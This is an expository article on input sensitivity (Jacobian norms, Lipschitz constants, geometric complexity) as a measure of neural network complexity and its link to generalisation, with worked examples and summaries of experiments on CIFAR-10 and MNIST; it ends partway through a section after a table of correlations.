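# Input sensitivity of neural networks as a measure of complexity, and its link to generalisation

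## The puzzle of generalisation and the idea of input sensitivity

The input sensitivity of a neural network is how much its output changes when its input changes slightly. By this measure of complexity, a function whose output changes sharply under small changes of input is more complex than one whose output changes gradually, regardless of the size of the network that computes it. Interest in the measure comes from the open problem in machine learning of why networks with far more parameters than training examples still do well on new examples.

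A classifying network is a function from inputs to scores. CIFAR-10, a standard research dataset, contains 60,000 colour photographs in ten classes, such as cats, ships and trucks. Each photograph is 32 by 32 pixels, with three colour values per pixel, so an input is a list of 3,072 numbers. The network turns that list into ten scores, called logits, and predicts the class with the highest score. The scores depend on the network's parameters, of which there are often millions. Training adjusts these parameters, usually by stochastic gradient descent, which makes many small corrections, each based on a few examples.

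The training error is the share of training examples that the function gets wrong. The true error is the probability that it misclassifies a new example from the same source. Experimenters can't compute the true error exactly, so they estimate it on a test set that plays no part in training. CIFAR-10, for example, has 50,000 photographs for training and 10,000 for testing. The generalisation gap is the true error minus the training error. A classifier can have a small gap and still be poor. On CIFAR-10, a function that always answers "cat" is wrong on nine in ten photographs in both the training and test sets, so its gap is about zero.

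A generalisation bound is a theorem that puts a ceiling on the gap. It has this form: with probability at least 1 − δ over the random draw of the training examples, the gap is below a stated quantity. For a single function, fixed before anybody looks at the data, this is ordinary sampling statistics, like estimating a vote from a poll. Training, however, picks its function after the data are in, and among many candidates one may fit the sample by luck. The usual proof therefore controls the gap for all the candidates at once, which is what theorists mean by uniform convergence. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, proves the simplest case. With K candidate functions and n training examples, the gap of every candidate is, with probability at least 1 − δ, no more than

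√[ (ln 2K + ln 1/δ) / 2n ].

For a million candidates, 50,000 examples and δ = 0.01, this comes to 0.014, or 1.4 percentage points, which is a useful bound. A real network with 1.65 million parameters of 32 bits each can compute at most 2 to the power 52.8 million different functions, and for that many candidates the same formula gives about 19. Since an error rate cannot exceed 1, this bound is true but useless. Such a bound is called vacuous.

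### Why counting parameters fails

An experiment in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2016) makes it hard to maintain that the calculation is too crude because training only reaches a small, simple part of what the network could compute, and that the bound should count only that part. The researchers replaced the labels of the CIFAR-10 training photographs with random ones and retrained the same networks with the same settings. Although the new labels had no relation to the images, a version of the Inception network with 1,649,402 parameters reached 100% training accuracy. Its test accuracy was 9.78%, no better than guessing. With the true labels, and without data augmentation or weight decay (two common aids to generalisation), the same network also reached 100% training accuracy and scored 85.75% on the test set.

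So the gap was about 14 percentage points in one run and about 90 in the other. Both runs used the same architecture, number of parameters and training procedure, so any measure of complexity that depends only on these takes the same value in both and cannot explain the difference. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, explain that this counts against the reply above, because if training could reach only a simple set of functions, training error on the random labels would have been high.

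Memorising a training set does not take a large network either. Zhang and colleagues constructed a two-layer network with 2n + d parameters that can reproduce any labelling of n examples, each made up of d numbers. For the CIFAR-10 training set, that is 103,072 parameters, a sixteenth as many as their Inception network had.

Bigger networks often generalise better than smaller ones, which we would not expect if spare capacity were harmful in itself. In *Sensitivity and Generalization in Neural Networks*, Novak, Bahri and colleagues (2018) compared 2,160 networks that all fitted the CIFAR-10 training set perfectly. The one that generalised best had around 10,000 times as many parameters as the smallest network that could fit the data. The forum post *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* contrasts neural networks with polynomials. A polynomial of degree 500,000 fitted to 50,000 points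 has some 450,000 spare degrees of freedom, so we should expect nonsense between the points. Yet a network with 500,000 parameters, trained on 50,000 pictures of handwritten digits, recognises new digits well.

Parameter counts can also understate complexity. The family of functions sign(sin(ax)) has a single parameter, a. Yet Zhao notes that it can match any pattern of plus and minus labels on any number of suitably chosen points, if a is large enough. The classical measure of capacity is the largest number of points that a family can label in every possible way, so by that measure this family is infinitely complex.

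### Measuring the function instead of the network

An alternative is to examine the function that training produced instead of the size of the network. Novak and colleagues introduce the idea with a small example that compares g(x) = x with f(x) = x³ sin x. The formula for f is more complicated, and over a wide range f is also more sensitive to its input. Near x = 10 its slope is about 1,000 in size, while the slope of g is 1. But if all the data lie between −0.01 and 0.01, f never rises above 0.00000001 and its slope never exceeds 0.000004. On that interval f is nearly constant while g still has a slope of 1, so which function is more sensitive depends on where the inputs lie.

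The point is fairly persuasive for images. Nearly all possible lists of 3,072 numbers are pictures of static, and a classifier's behaviour on static has no bearing on its error on photographs, so complexity has to be judged in the region where the data lie.

Intuitively, low sensitivity should go with good predictions because nearby inputs usually share a label. A photograph of a cat still shows a cat after a few pixels are brightened. If the true labels and the learned function both vary slowly, getting a training example right makes it much easier to get its neighbours right. Memorising random labels brings no such benefit, because the function must change its answer between neighbours for no reason. Novak and colleagues treat this as a prior belief about image classification, and find it much easier to defend than a belief about how many parameters the right network should have.

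A constant function, such as a classifier that always answers "cat", has zero sensitivity but has learned nothing. Sensitivity is therefore useful only for comparing functions that fit the training data about equally well. For this reason, Novak and colleagues kept only networks with perfect training accuracy in nearly all their comparisons.

Some of the functions a network has to learn are also sensitive to their input. The parity of a string of bits (whether the number of ones is odd) changes whenever a bit is flipped, so a learner that prefers insensitive functions will prefer wrong ones. Novak and colleagues give weather forecasting as a practical case where their findings may not carry over.

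What counts as "nearby" also depends on how the input is encoded. If a network takes pixel values from 0 to 255 instead of 0 to 1, and its first layer is adjusted to match, its predictions stay the same but every slope shrinks by a factor of 255. Comparisons of sensitivity therefore make sense only on a common input scale. Sterkenburg and colleagues raise this dependence on encoding as an objection to measures of the simplicity of single functions in general.

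### Margin, covering number, Rademacher complexity

Theorems that connect sensitivity with the gap rely on a few standard quantities.

The margin of an example is the score of the correct class minus the highest other score. If a photograph of a cat scores 7 for cat, 4 for dog and less for everything else, its margin is 3. If the photograph were of a dog and got the same scores, its margin would be −3 and the prediction would be wrong. The input margin is the distance the input must move before the predicted class changes. Sensitivity links the two margins. If the difference between any two scores can change by at most 6 per unit of distance, the cat photograph keeps its predicted class until the input has moved at least half a unit. A large margin alone means little, since doubling all the scores doubles every margin and changes no prediction.

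A covering number is the number of balls of a given radius needed to cover a set. Five intervals of radius 0.1 cover the line from 0 to 1. A square of side 1 takes 25 squares of half-width 0.1, and a cube takes 125 cubes. In 3,072 dimensions the count is 5 to the power 3,072, which has more than 2,000 digits. If a function barely changes within each ball, one training example per ball is enough to approximate it, but this requires at least as many examples as balls. One can also cover a set of functions by choosing finitely many representatives so that every function in the set is close to one of them. This makes the counting formula for K candidates usable for infinite sets.

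Rademacher complexity measures how well a set of functions can fit pure noise. A fair coin toss gives each of n training inputs a label of +1 or −1. The complexity is the expected value, over these random labels, of the highest average of label times output that any function in the set achieves. If the set contains only the two constant functions, +1 and −1, then on two inputs the labels match half the time, which allows a perfect fit, and otherwise the best average is 0, so the complexity is 1/2. On 100 inputs it falls to about 0.08. A set that can produce every labelling has complexity 1 at any sample size. Zhao states a theorem that bounds the generalisation gap by roughly this complexity plus a term that shrinks as the sample grows. Zhang and colleagues concluded from their experiments with random labels that the complexity of the networks they tested must be close to 1, which makes the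 bound vacuous.

### Correlation, bound and explanation

People make three different claims about input sensitivity and generalisation, and evidence for one of them is often no evidence for the others.

The most modest claim is that sensitivity correlates with the generalisation gap, so that across many trained networks, the less sensitive ones tend to have smaller gaps. This can be measured, but the correlation may come from a common cause. Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019) point out in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* that changing a training setting such as batch size may shift both the measure and the gap, even if neither affects the other. They give the example of a hypothetical measure that tracks network depth perfectly and is otherwise random. Its rank correlation with the gap would be 0.36 over their whole pool of trained networks, but would average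 only 0.11 within groups of networks that differ in just one setting.

Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, add a stress test that checks whether a measure stays stable when a change in training hardly affects test error. Many measures fail this test. In one of their experiments, switching the optimiser changed the path norm, a measure computed from a network's weights, from around 100,000 to around 0.1 but barely changed test error. The path norm is not a measure of input sensitivity, but measures of input sensitivity should be tested in the same way.

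Sensitivity provably bounds the generalisation gap, but the bound may be too loose to be useful. In 2019, Jiang and colleagues judged almost all existing bounds vacuous on the deep-learning tasks of the time, so they did not treat the proofs as evidence of causation. Six years later, Zhang and Louis still described tight bounds as elusive, with a few exceptions.

In *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, Nagarajan and Kolter (2019) ask that a generalisation bound be small, apply to the network as trained, and vary with width and depth as the real gap does. It should also grow with the proportion of random labels and fall at the right rate as the training set grows. They knew of no bound that met all these requirements. They also constructed cases in which a network generalises almost perfectly but every two-sided uniform-convergence bound is nearly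 vacuous, even if it considers only the functions that training produces.

The most ambitious claim is that sensitivity explains the gap. A non-vacuous bound would help support this claim but would not be enough. Sterkenburg and colleagues argue that the classical theorems tie generalisation to the size of a whole class of functions, and say they know of no comparable theorem for the simplicity of the one function that training returns. Bounds that start from a property of the trained network use it to define a class, and the theorem is about that class. Calling a slowly varying function "simple" and appealing to Occam's razor does not supply the missing theorem. I think they are right, so an explanation based on input sensitivity needs two facts from outside the theorem. The true labels in the task must vary slowly where the data lie, and training must tend to end at functions that vary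 slowly too. Novak and colleagues acknowledge that their correlation does not explain why large networks end up less sensitive. They conjecture that a large network has many more ways of fitting the same data, including insensitive ones, while a small network has so little room that the data force its weights to extreme values.

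## How input sensitivity is defined and measured

To test any of these claims, researchers need a number for how much a network's output changes. They have defined several, which differ in the changes of input they consider, in where they look, and in whether they average or take the worst case. A network with two inputs and one output is small enough to work through by hand:

f(x) = 3·ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁).

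ReLU, a standard component of neural networks, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0, so f equals 3(x₁ − x₂) when x₁ is larger and x₂ − x₁ when x₂ is larger. The graph of f is a valley with one steep side and one gentle side, and its floor is the line x₁ = x₂. The data in this example are two points, (1, 0) on the steep side, where f = 3, and (0, 1) on the gentle side, where f = 1.

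### Sensitivity at a single point

The Jacobian J is the matrix of partial derivatives of the outputs with respect to the inputs, with one row per output and one column per input. For a CIFAR-10 classifier it has 10 rows and 3,072 columns. A small displacement δ of the input changes the output by about Jδ. In the small network J is (3, −3) at the first data point and (−1, 1) at the second.

The Frobenius norm of J is the root of the sum of its squared entries, and it measures the response to random noise. Add independent Gaussian noise of mean zero and variance ε to every input coordinate. Output i then changes by about Σⱼ Jᵢⱼδⱼ. Squaring this sum produces terms with δⱼδₖ. When j and k differ, the two noises are independent and their product averages to zero. When they are the same, the product averages to ε. Only the squared entries of J survive, and summing over the outputs gives the formula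 that Novak and colleagues use to interpret their measure:

E‖f(x + δ) − f(x)‖² ≈ ε · Σᵢⱼ Jᵢⱼ² = ε‖J‖²_F.

At (1, 0) the output changes by 3δ₁ − 3δ₂, whose expected square is 9ε + 9ε = 18ε. At (0, 1) the expected square is 2ε. Dividing by ε gives squared Frobenius norms of 18 and 2.

The spectral norm is the largest factor by which J stretches any vector, so it gives the response to a perturbation in the worst direction. At (1, 0) the worst direction is (1, −1), and a step of length r along it changes the output by √18·r, or about 4.24r. A step along (1, 1) does not change the output. The root-mean-square change over random directions is 3r.

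A network with one output and d inputs is √d times as sensitive to a change in the worst direction as to one in a typical direction. This factor is √2 for two inputs and about 55 for 3,072, and it is the difference between average-case and adversarial sensitivity. A classifier may hardly respond to random noise but still change its answer under an equally small perturbation designed to mislead it. An input altered in this way is called an adversarial example.

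The difference comes mainly from the perturbations, because random noise spreads its length over 3,072 directions and the Jacobian responds to at most ten of them. The choice of norm matters less, since with ten outputs the Frobenius norm is at most √10, or about 3.2, times the spectral norm. Novak and colleagues describe their measure as average-case.

### Averages over data and maxima over regions

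We can learn little about a whole function from its sensitivity at a single point. *Why neural networks find simple solutions* (Dherin, Munn and colleagues, 2022) defines geometric complexity as the average squared Frobenius norm of the logits' Jacobian over a data set. For the small network, the geometric complexity is (18 + 2)/2 = 10.

This measure is also called discrete Dirichlet energy, after the integral of the squared slope over a region. Dherin, Munn and Barrett (2021), in *The Geometric Occam's Razor Implicit in Deep Learning*, motivate it using the length of a curve. Over a short interval, a curve is longer than the interval by a factor of √(1 + slope²), which is about 1 + slope²/2 when the slope is small. A function with low energy therefore has a graph with little unnecessary length. The 2021 definition keeps the factor of one half, so it would give the small network a score of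 5.

Novak and colleagues average the norm instead of its square. For the small network, that would give (√18 + √2)/2 ≈ 2.83, while the square root of the geometric complexity is about 3.16. Squaring gives more weight to examples with large norms, so a few of them can dominate geometric complexity.

The Lipschitz constant is the largest ratio of output change to input change between any two points in a region. It is global if the region is the whole input space, and local if the region is smaller, for example a ball around one input. Scaman and Virmaux (2018), in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*, state the standard result that the global constant equals the largest spectral norm of the Jacobian over the input space. For the small network, this is √18 ≈ 4.24. A ball of radius 0.5 around (0, 1) lies entirely on the side where the Jacobian's spectral norm is smaller, so its local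 constant is √2 ≈ 1.41.

Geometric complexity is at most the squared Lipschitz constant times the number of inputs or outputs, whichever is smaller. In this example, the geometric complexity is 10 and the bound is 18. There is no similar upper bound on the Lipschitz constant in terms of geometric complexity. If the data point (1, 0) moved to (0, 2), both points would lie on the gentle side and the geometric complexity would fall to 2, but the global Lipschitz constant would stay at 4.24. A high Lipschitz constant may therefore reflect behaviour in a part of the input space that contains no data.

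### Larger perturbations

Derivatives describe the effect of infinitesimal changes in the input. One can also add noise of a chosen size to the input and average the squared change in output, which requires no linear approximation. At (1, 0), noise of variance 0.01 per coordinate gives 0.18, as the Jacobian predicts. Noise of variance 1 gives about 11.0 instead of the predicted 18, because many of the perturbed points land on the gentle side. At (0, 1), the same noise gives about 2.6 instead of the predicted 2. A staircase-shaped function has zero slope almost everywhere, so only noise wide enough to reach the next step changes its output.

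Novak and colleagues also measure how often the slope changes. A ReLU network is linear within each of many regions of input space, and each region corresponds to one pattern of active and inactive units. They move an image along a closed path by shifting it horizontally, sample about a million points on the path, and count how many units switch on or off between neighbouring points. In the small network, both units switch at the midpoint of the straight line from (1, 0) to (0, 1), so the count is 2.

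This count is loosely related to curvature but does not reflect how sharp the bends are. If the 3 in the formula for f became 300, the valley would bend far more sharply, but the count would still be 2. Novak and colleagues say that adding up the actual changes in slope would measure curvature more closely but takes too much computation on a densely sampled path.

### Estimating the Jacobian norm

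Software for training neural networks normally computes vector-Jacobian products instead of the full Jacobian J. A backward pass takes a vector v with one entry per output and returns the product vᵀJ. If v is 1 for one output and 0 for the others, this product is one row of J. Computing the exact Frobenius norm this way takes one backward pass per class, which means 10 passes for CIFAR-10 and 1,000 for ImageNet, a larger image dataset.

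Hoffman, Roberts and Yaida (2019), in *Robust Learning with Jacobian Regularization*, avoid this cost with random projections. For a network with C outputs, they draw v at random from the vectors of length 1 and use the identity

‖J‖²_F = C · E‖vᵀJ‖².

As in the noise calculation, products of different coordinates of v average to zero. Each squared coordinate averages 1/C. One random v gives an unbiased but noisy estimate, and the error falls in inverse proportion to the square root of the product of the number of projections and the number of examples.

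Hoffman and colleagues used the estimate as a penalty during training. On handwritten digits, with batches of 100 images, a single projection per image produced networks almost identical to those trained with the exact norm. Training took about 1.3 times as long as without the penalty, and about twice as long in the worst case they observed. *Gradient Regularization Improves Accuracy of Discriminative Models* (2017) had already reported that using a random projection of the Jacobian did not reduce accuracy.

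The random vectors can also be drawn from the input space, in which case they multiply J from the other side. *The Geometric Structure of Models Learning Sparse Data* (2026) uses such vectors to exclude the direction of the input itself, along which a change only rescales the input.

Finite differences can measure sensitivity without derivatives, so they work even for a network whose internals are hidden. *Nuclear Norm Regularization for Deep Learning* (2024) evaluates the network at x and at x plus small Gaussian noise, averages the squared change in output and divides by the noise variance. The noise must be small enough for the linear approximation to hold, but large enough that rounding errors do not dominate the difference.

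Power iteration is the usual method for computing the spectral norm at a point. It starts from a random input vector, multiplies it by J and then by Jᵀ, rescales the result to length 1, and repeats. The vector gradually turns towards the direction that J stretches most.

Software can compute the wrong derivative at a point where a ReLU switches on or off. In *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks*, Jordan and Dimakis (2020) give the example 2x − ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), which equals x everywhere and so has slope 1. The deep-learning library PyTorch sets the slope of ReLU at zero to 0, so it returns a slope of 2 at x = 0. Jordan and Dimakis prove that errors of this kind can occur only in a vanishingly small share of all possible ReLU networks.

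### Why the exact Lipschitz constant is hard to compute

The maximum Jacobian norm over all inputs is harder to compute than an average over data. A ReLU network has one Jacobian per linear patch, so in principle we could list the patches and take the largest norm. But with n units in each hidden layer, d inputs and ℓ layers, the number of patches can grow like n to the power (ℓ − 1)d. For three layers, 100 units per hidden layer and five inputs, that is 10²⁰.

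Scaman and Virmaux proved that computing the Lipschitz constant exactly is NP-hard even for two-layer networks. No known algorithm does this in time polynomial in the network's size, and most computer scientists believe none exists. The difficulty is in finding which combination of active hidden units stretches the input most, and their proof shows that this is at least as hard as a quadratic optimisation problem already known to be NP-hard.

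Even a good approximation is hard to compute in the worst case. Jordan and Dimakis showed, under a standard assumption about computation, that no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an estimate within a factor that grows almost linearly with the size of the network. Their result holds when distance is measured by the sum of the coordinate changes or by the largest one.

Having few inputs does not help either. In *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025), Froese, Grillo and colleagues proved under the same assumption that the number of inputs must appear in the exponent of the running time, so listing the patches is close to the best possible method. They found an efficient algorithm for the special case where the network computes a convex function and distance is measured as the sum of coordinate changes. *Convex Networks Remain Hard to Certify*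 (2026) shows that the problem stays hard even for convex networks when distance is Euclidean.

In practice, people compute upper bounds. The simplest is the product of the spectral norms of the weight matrices, which is valid because a ReLU never increases a distance. In the small network, the first layer has rows (1, −1) and (−1, 1) and spectral norm 2. The second layer, (3, 1), has norm √10, so the product is 2√10 ≈ 6.32, about 49% above the true value of 4.24. The bound would be exact only if the ReLUs could turn the direction that the first layer stretches most into the direction that the second layer stretches most, which they cannot do here.

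This slack multiplies with depth. Scaman and Virmaux trained networks with 20 units per layer on two-dimensional data, where a grid search comes close to the true Lipschitz constant. They compared the grid search result with the product bound and with their own method, SeqLip, which searches for the worst pattern of active units between each pair of neighbouring layers.

| Layers | Product of spectral norms | SeqLip | Grid search | Largest value at the data points |
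|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 33.04 | 21.47 | 6.56 | 4.36 |
| 5 | 134.4 | 72.87 | 7.1 | 6.77 |
| 7 | 294.6 | 130.2 | 6.51 | 5.4 |
| 10 | 19,248 | 2,463 | 17.1 | 10.04 |

The product of the spectral norms is five times too large at four layers and more than 1,100 times too large at ten. For AlexNet, an early image classifier, the product was 36 million and SeqLip gave about 5.5 million, but it was not known how far either figure was from the true value. A ranking of deep networks by this product may therefore mostly reflect how loose the bound is.

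Later methods give tighter bounds but need more computation. LipSDP turns the search for a bound into a semidefinite program, a type of optimisation problem that computers can solve reliably, but the program grows with the depth of the network. ECLipsE builds an approximate solution in stages, and its bounds are nearly as tight as LipSDP's, according to *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* (2026). *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (2025) compared such methods on random networks with five inputs, using a time limit of ten minutes. SeqLip did not finish on networks with five layers, LipSDP was reasonably accurate but its running time rose quickly, and the fastest ECLipsE variant was almost instantaneous.

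Exact methods exist for small networks. Jordan and Dimakis wrote LipMIP, which uses a general solver for optimisation with whole-number variables. They did not expect it to scale to the largest image classifiers, and recommended it mainly for checking estimates from faster methods. *ExLipBaB* (2026) divides the input region into pieces and discards those that cannot contain the maximum. It can stop at any time and still return valid upper and lower bounds. CLEVER instead samples slopes near an input and extrapolates statistically to the largest one. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), a review of these methods, describes CLEVER's estimates as often tight but not guaranteed.

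### Choices that change the answer

Measurements of the same network's input sensitivity can differ because of choices unrelated to its predictions. The most serious problem is the scale of the output. Multiplying all the logits by 10 leaves every predicted class unchanged but multiplies the Lipschitz constant by 10 and the geometric complexity by 100, so a low value of either measure may only mean that the logits are small.

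Measuring probabilities instead of logits, as Novak and colleagues do, does not remove the problem. The softmax function, which turns logits into probabilities, flattens out when one class's logit is far above the others. With two classes and a logit difference of 2, the probability of the leading class changes 0.105 times as fast as the difference. If the logits are multiplied by 10, the difference becomes 20, and the probability changes only 0.00000002 times as fast as the original difference. The multiplication therefore makes the probabilities about five million times less sensitive, even though the logits become ten times more sensitive. Because the flattening depends only on confidence, sensitivity looks just as low for a confident wrong answer as for a confident right one.

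*Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz* (2025) proves that softmax at least halves the distance between any two logit vectors, so the Lipschitz constant of the probabilities is at most half that of the logits. The factor measured on an image classifier's logits stayed well below one half. Novak and colleagues report that sensitivity predicted test performance less well when measured on the logits than on the probabilities, whereas *Gradient Regularization Improves Accuracy of Discriminative Models* found logits somewhat better as the target of a training penalty, so the better choice depends on the purpose.

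One remedy is to divide the sensitivity by the margin, since rescaling the logits changes both by the same factor. Another, from *Characterizing Well-Behaved vs. Pathological Deep Neural Networks* (Labatie, 2019), is to divide the noise by the natural variation of the signal, at both the input and the output. In the small network, input noise of variance ε produces output noise of variance 10ε on average. Each input coordinate is 0 at one point and 1 at the other, so its variance is 1/4. The outputs, 3 and 1, have variance 1. The ratio of noise to signal is therefore 4ε at the input and 10ε at the output. Labatie's normalised sensitivity is the square root of the output ratio divided by the input ratio, √(10/4), or about 1.58. A value above 1 means that the network amplifies noise relative to the signal. Rescaling the logits does not change the value, and neither does rescaling the inputs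 if the first layer compensates.

Without such a correction, networks can be compared fairly only if their inputs are on the same scale, as the example of pixel values from 0 to 255 showed. Novak and colleagues normalised all inputs to mean zero and variance one before comparing networks.

Measured sensitivity also depends on the points at which the Jacobian is evaluated. Dherin and colleagues use the training set, because their theory concerns the effect of training at those points. Novak and colleagues use test points, which better show how the function behaves on new data because it was not trained to fit them. Neither choice requires labels.

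A sensitivity measure can miss a problem if the neighbourhood it covers is too large or too small. Karakasis and Sidiropoulos (2026), in *Penalizing Localized Dirichlet Energies in Low Rank Tensor Products*, study models that add up products of one-variable functions. If each factor has size 0.5, a product over 20 inputs is about one millionth. Such a model can fit every training point and still have a tiny Dirichlet energy over the whole input space, because it is almost zero except for spikes near the data. Measuring the slope only at the training points may also miss these spikes, since the slope at the top of a spike is zero. Karakasis and Sidiropoulos instead integrate the squared slope over small cubes centred on the training points. The width of the cubes is adjustable, so the measure can range from nearly pointwise to nearly global.

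### Language models

A language model takes tokens as input, which are words or pieces of words, and a token cannot be changed slightly. But the model first replaces each token with an embedding, a list of numbers from a lookup table. The rest of the model is a function of these continuous values, so researchers can compute its Jacobian with respect to the embeddings and apply the measures above.

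Almost all points between two embeddings correspond to no text, so replacing one word with another is a jump, and the slope at the starting point may be a poor guide to how much the output changes. A local Lipschitz constant does limit that change. If two embeddings are 1.5 apart and the constant is 4 over a ball that contains both, the swap can change the output by at most 6. The scaling problem also applies here, since doubling all the embeddings and halving the weights applied to them leaves the model's response to every text unchanged but halves its measured sensitivity.

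Transformers, the usual architecture for language models, raise a further difficulty. The weight their attention layers give each token depends on products of pairs of input vectors, so the slope can grow without limit as the vectors get longer. *Semantic Smoothing for Language Models via Distribution Estimation and Embeddings* (2026) notes that attention has no global Lipschitz constant for this reason, but has a finite one if the input vectors are bounded. *Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers* (2026) also treats attention layers as Lipschitz only locally. The bounded case is the relevant one because a finite vocabulary has a longest embedding. Even then, the constant grows with the square root of the number of tokens, so it is ten times as high for a passage of 10,000 tokens as for one of 100.

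## What experiments on trained networks show

In 2018, Novak and colleagues ran the largest of the early studies of input sensitivity in trained networks. They trained 335,671 fully connected networks, in which every unit in a layer feeds every unit in the next, on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. They cropped the photographs to the central 24 by 24 pixels. They randomly varied the width from one unit per layer to 65,536, the depth from 2 layers to 65, and the activation function, optimiser, learning rate, batch size and scale of the initial weights. They also trained some networks on random labels. Small networks are over-represented because large ones took too long to train.

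For CIFAR-10, the researchers then kept only the 2,160 networks that classified every training photograph correctly. For CIFAR-100, they required only 99.9% training accuracy and kept 2,097. When a network makes no training errors, its generalisation gap equals its error rate on new photographs.

Among these networks, those with a larger Jacobian norm (of the class probabilities, averaged over test photographs) tended to have a larger generalisation gap. This held on all four image datasets in the study. Training loss predicted generalisation poorly by comparison. The network that generalised best had a training loss many orders of magnitude higher than some that generalised worse.

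The other measure in the study, the number of units that switch on or off along a path between shifted copies of an image, failed in this comparison. It depended strongly on how many units a network had. The small network from the previous section shows why. If we replace each of its two hidden units with two identical copies and halve the copies' outgoing weights, the function stays the same, but the number of switches between the two data points rises from 2 to 4.

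### Changing one setting at a time

Novak and colleagues also compared pairs of networks that differed in a single respect, which rules out the other settings as a common cause. They ran four such comparisons:

- true labels against random labels
- training with randomly shifted and mirrored photographs against training without them
- ReLU units against HardSigmoid units, whose output cannot leave the range from 0 to 1
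- training on small batches against training on all 50,000 photographs at once.

In each comparison, the option with the smaller generalisation gap also had the smaller Jacobian norm. The result for labels matters most for explaining generalisation, because the Jacobian norm differs between the two cases while the parameter count does not. The result for ReLU is more surprising, since one might expect units with a bounded output to be more stable.

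Two of the comparisons are less well controlled than the others. Few networks fitted the shifted and mirrored photographs perfectly, so the researchers dropped the requirement of 100% training accuracy there and checked instead that test accuracy had risen. Full-batch training always used L-BFGS, an optimiser that estimates the curvature of the loss, so that comparison changed the algorithm as well as the batch size. It was also the only comparison where the count of switches did not follow the generalisation gap.

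### Near the data and away from it

A single network's sensitivity also varies across inputs. Novak and colleagues trained a 20-layer network on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, 128 times from different starting points, and measured its sensitivity along ellipses in the input space. Along a randomly placed ellipse, which almost certainly passes near no digits, the Jacobian norm stayed level. Along an ellipse through three training digits, it dropped sharply near each digit. Between the digits, it was higher when they belonged to different classes than when all three belonged to the same class. The density of switches followed the same pattern. A single maximum over the whole input space would not show these differences.

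### How much of the correlation is confidence?

These experiments use the Jacobian of the probabilities. Because of the softmax, these change less with the logits when a network is confident. Novak and colleagues worked out what this implies at a single test point. Let p be the network's probability for the correct class. The cross-entropy loss, which training reduces, is l = −ln p at that point, so p = e^(−l). A small rise in the correct class's logit raises p by p(1 − p) times that amount. A small rise in the logit of another class, with probability pⱼ, lowers p by p·pⱼ times that amount.

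Suppose that every logit has a slope of about the same size, √M, and that the slopes of different logits point in unrelated directions. The squared slopes then add up, and the squared slope of p is about

M · p² · [(1 − p)² + Σⱼ pⱼ²].

The wrong classes share a total probability of 1 − p. The sum of their squares is largest, (1 − p)², when one wrong class has all of it. It is smallest, (1 − p)²/(n − 1), when all n − 1 wrong classes have equal shares. So the slope of p lies between

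√(nM/(n − 1)) · e^(−l)(1 − e^(−l)) and √(2M) · e^(−l)(1 − e^(−l)).

For ten classes the constants in front are 1.05√M and 1.41√M. Under these assumptions the loss at a point almost fixes the slope there, through a factor that rises and then falls:

| Probability of the correct class | Loss l | e^(−l)(1 − e^(−l)) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.25 |
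| 0.1 | 2.3 | 0.09 |
| 0.001 | 6.9 | 0.001 |

The factor is as small for a confident mistake as for a confident right answer, so a low Jacobian norm at a point doesn't show that the network classified it correctly. In measurements on 1,000 test images per dataset, some misclassified images had norms many orders of magnitude below those of correctly classified ones. A high norm does suggest an error, because the images with the very highest norms were mostly misclassified.

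The same reasoning applies to the averages used in the main result. A network's average Jacobian norm is roughly the slope of its logits multiplied by its uncertainty about the test photographs. A network whose predictions are uncertain for many of them will have a high average norm even if its logits have ordinary slopes, and it probably gets more of them wrong. Some of the correlation between the norm and the generalisation gap therefore probably reflects a correlation between uncertainty and error. That would help to explain why the Jacobian of the logits, which does not include uncertainty, predicted test performance less well. Novak and colleagues do not report a simple control for this, which would be to compute the average uncertainty alone, without any derivatives, and see how much the Jacobian adds.

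Confidence can't fully explain these results, though. Once every training photograph is classified correctly, a lower training loss means more confidence on those photographs, but training loss did not predict the gap. The count of switches does not involve the softmax, yet it was lower near the training digits and followed the gap in three of the four paired comparisons.

### Sensitivity and the variance of the test loss

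Forouzesh, Salehi and Thiran (2020), in *Generalization Comparison of Deep Neural Networks via Output Sensitivity*, went further and tried to derive the test loss from sensitivity. They started from a standard split of expected squared error into variance and bias. If we train the same design many times from different random starting points, the outputs for a given photograph differ between runs. The variance is the spread of these outputs around their average, and the bias is the squared distance from that average to the right answer. When the labels have no noise, the two add up to the expected squared error.

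Sensitivity enters through the variance. In a ReLU network without constant terms, the output at an input x is exactly the Jacobian times x, and noise ε changes the output by about the Jacobian times ε. Now suppose that the weights are independent random numbers with mean zero. For one hidden layer of H units, D inputs and weight variances v₁ and v₂, the expected square of an output is

½ · H · D · v₁ · v₂ · σₓ²,

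where σₓ² is the mean square of an input coordinate and the ½ comes from the half of the ReLUs that are active. The expected square of the change due to noise is the same expression with the noise variance σ_ε² in place of σₓ². The variance across networks is therefore the sensitivity S multiplied by σₓ²/σ_ε². If the bias is negligible, a rough conversion from squared error to cross-entropy gives, for ten classes,

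test loss ≈ √(0.45 · S · σₓ²/σ_ε²).

Trained weights are not independent random numbers, and Forouzesh and colleagues themselves call the approximation crude. To test it, they trained networks on only 1,000 CIFAR-10 photographs, which made it practical to bring the training loss close to zero, and evaluated them on all 10,000 test photographs. They added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the inputs and averaged each result over ten runs. Forouzesh and colleagues report these correlations between the logarithms of sensitivity and test loss:

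| Networks compared | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Well-known convolutional designs (AlexNet, VGG, ResNet) and a simpler one | 0.97 |
| Fully connected, 2 to 7 layers | 0.96 |
| Convolutional, 1 to 4 layers | 0.97 |
| Fully connected, 4 layers, with and without common regularisers | 0.91 |
| Fully connected, with different scales of initial weights | 0.96 |
| Sensitivity before training, against test loss after it | 0.98 |
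| Fully connected, predicting house prices | 0.77 |

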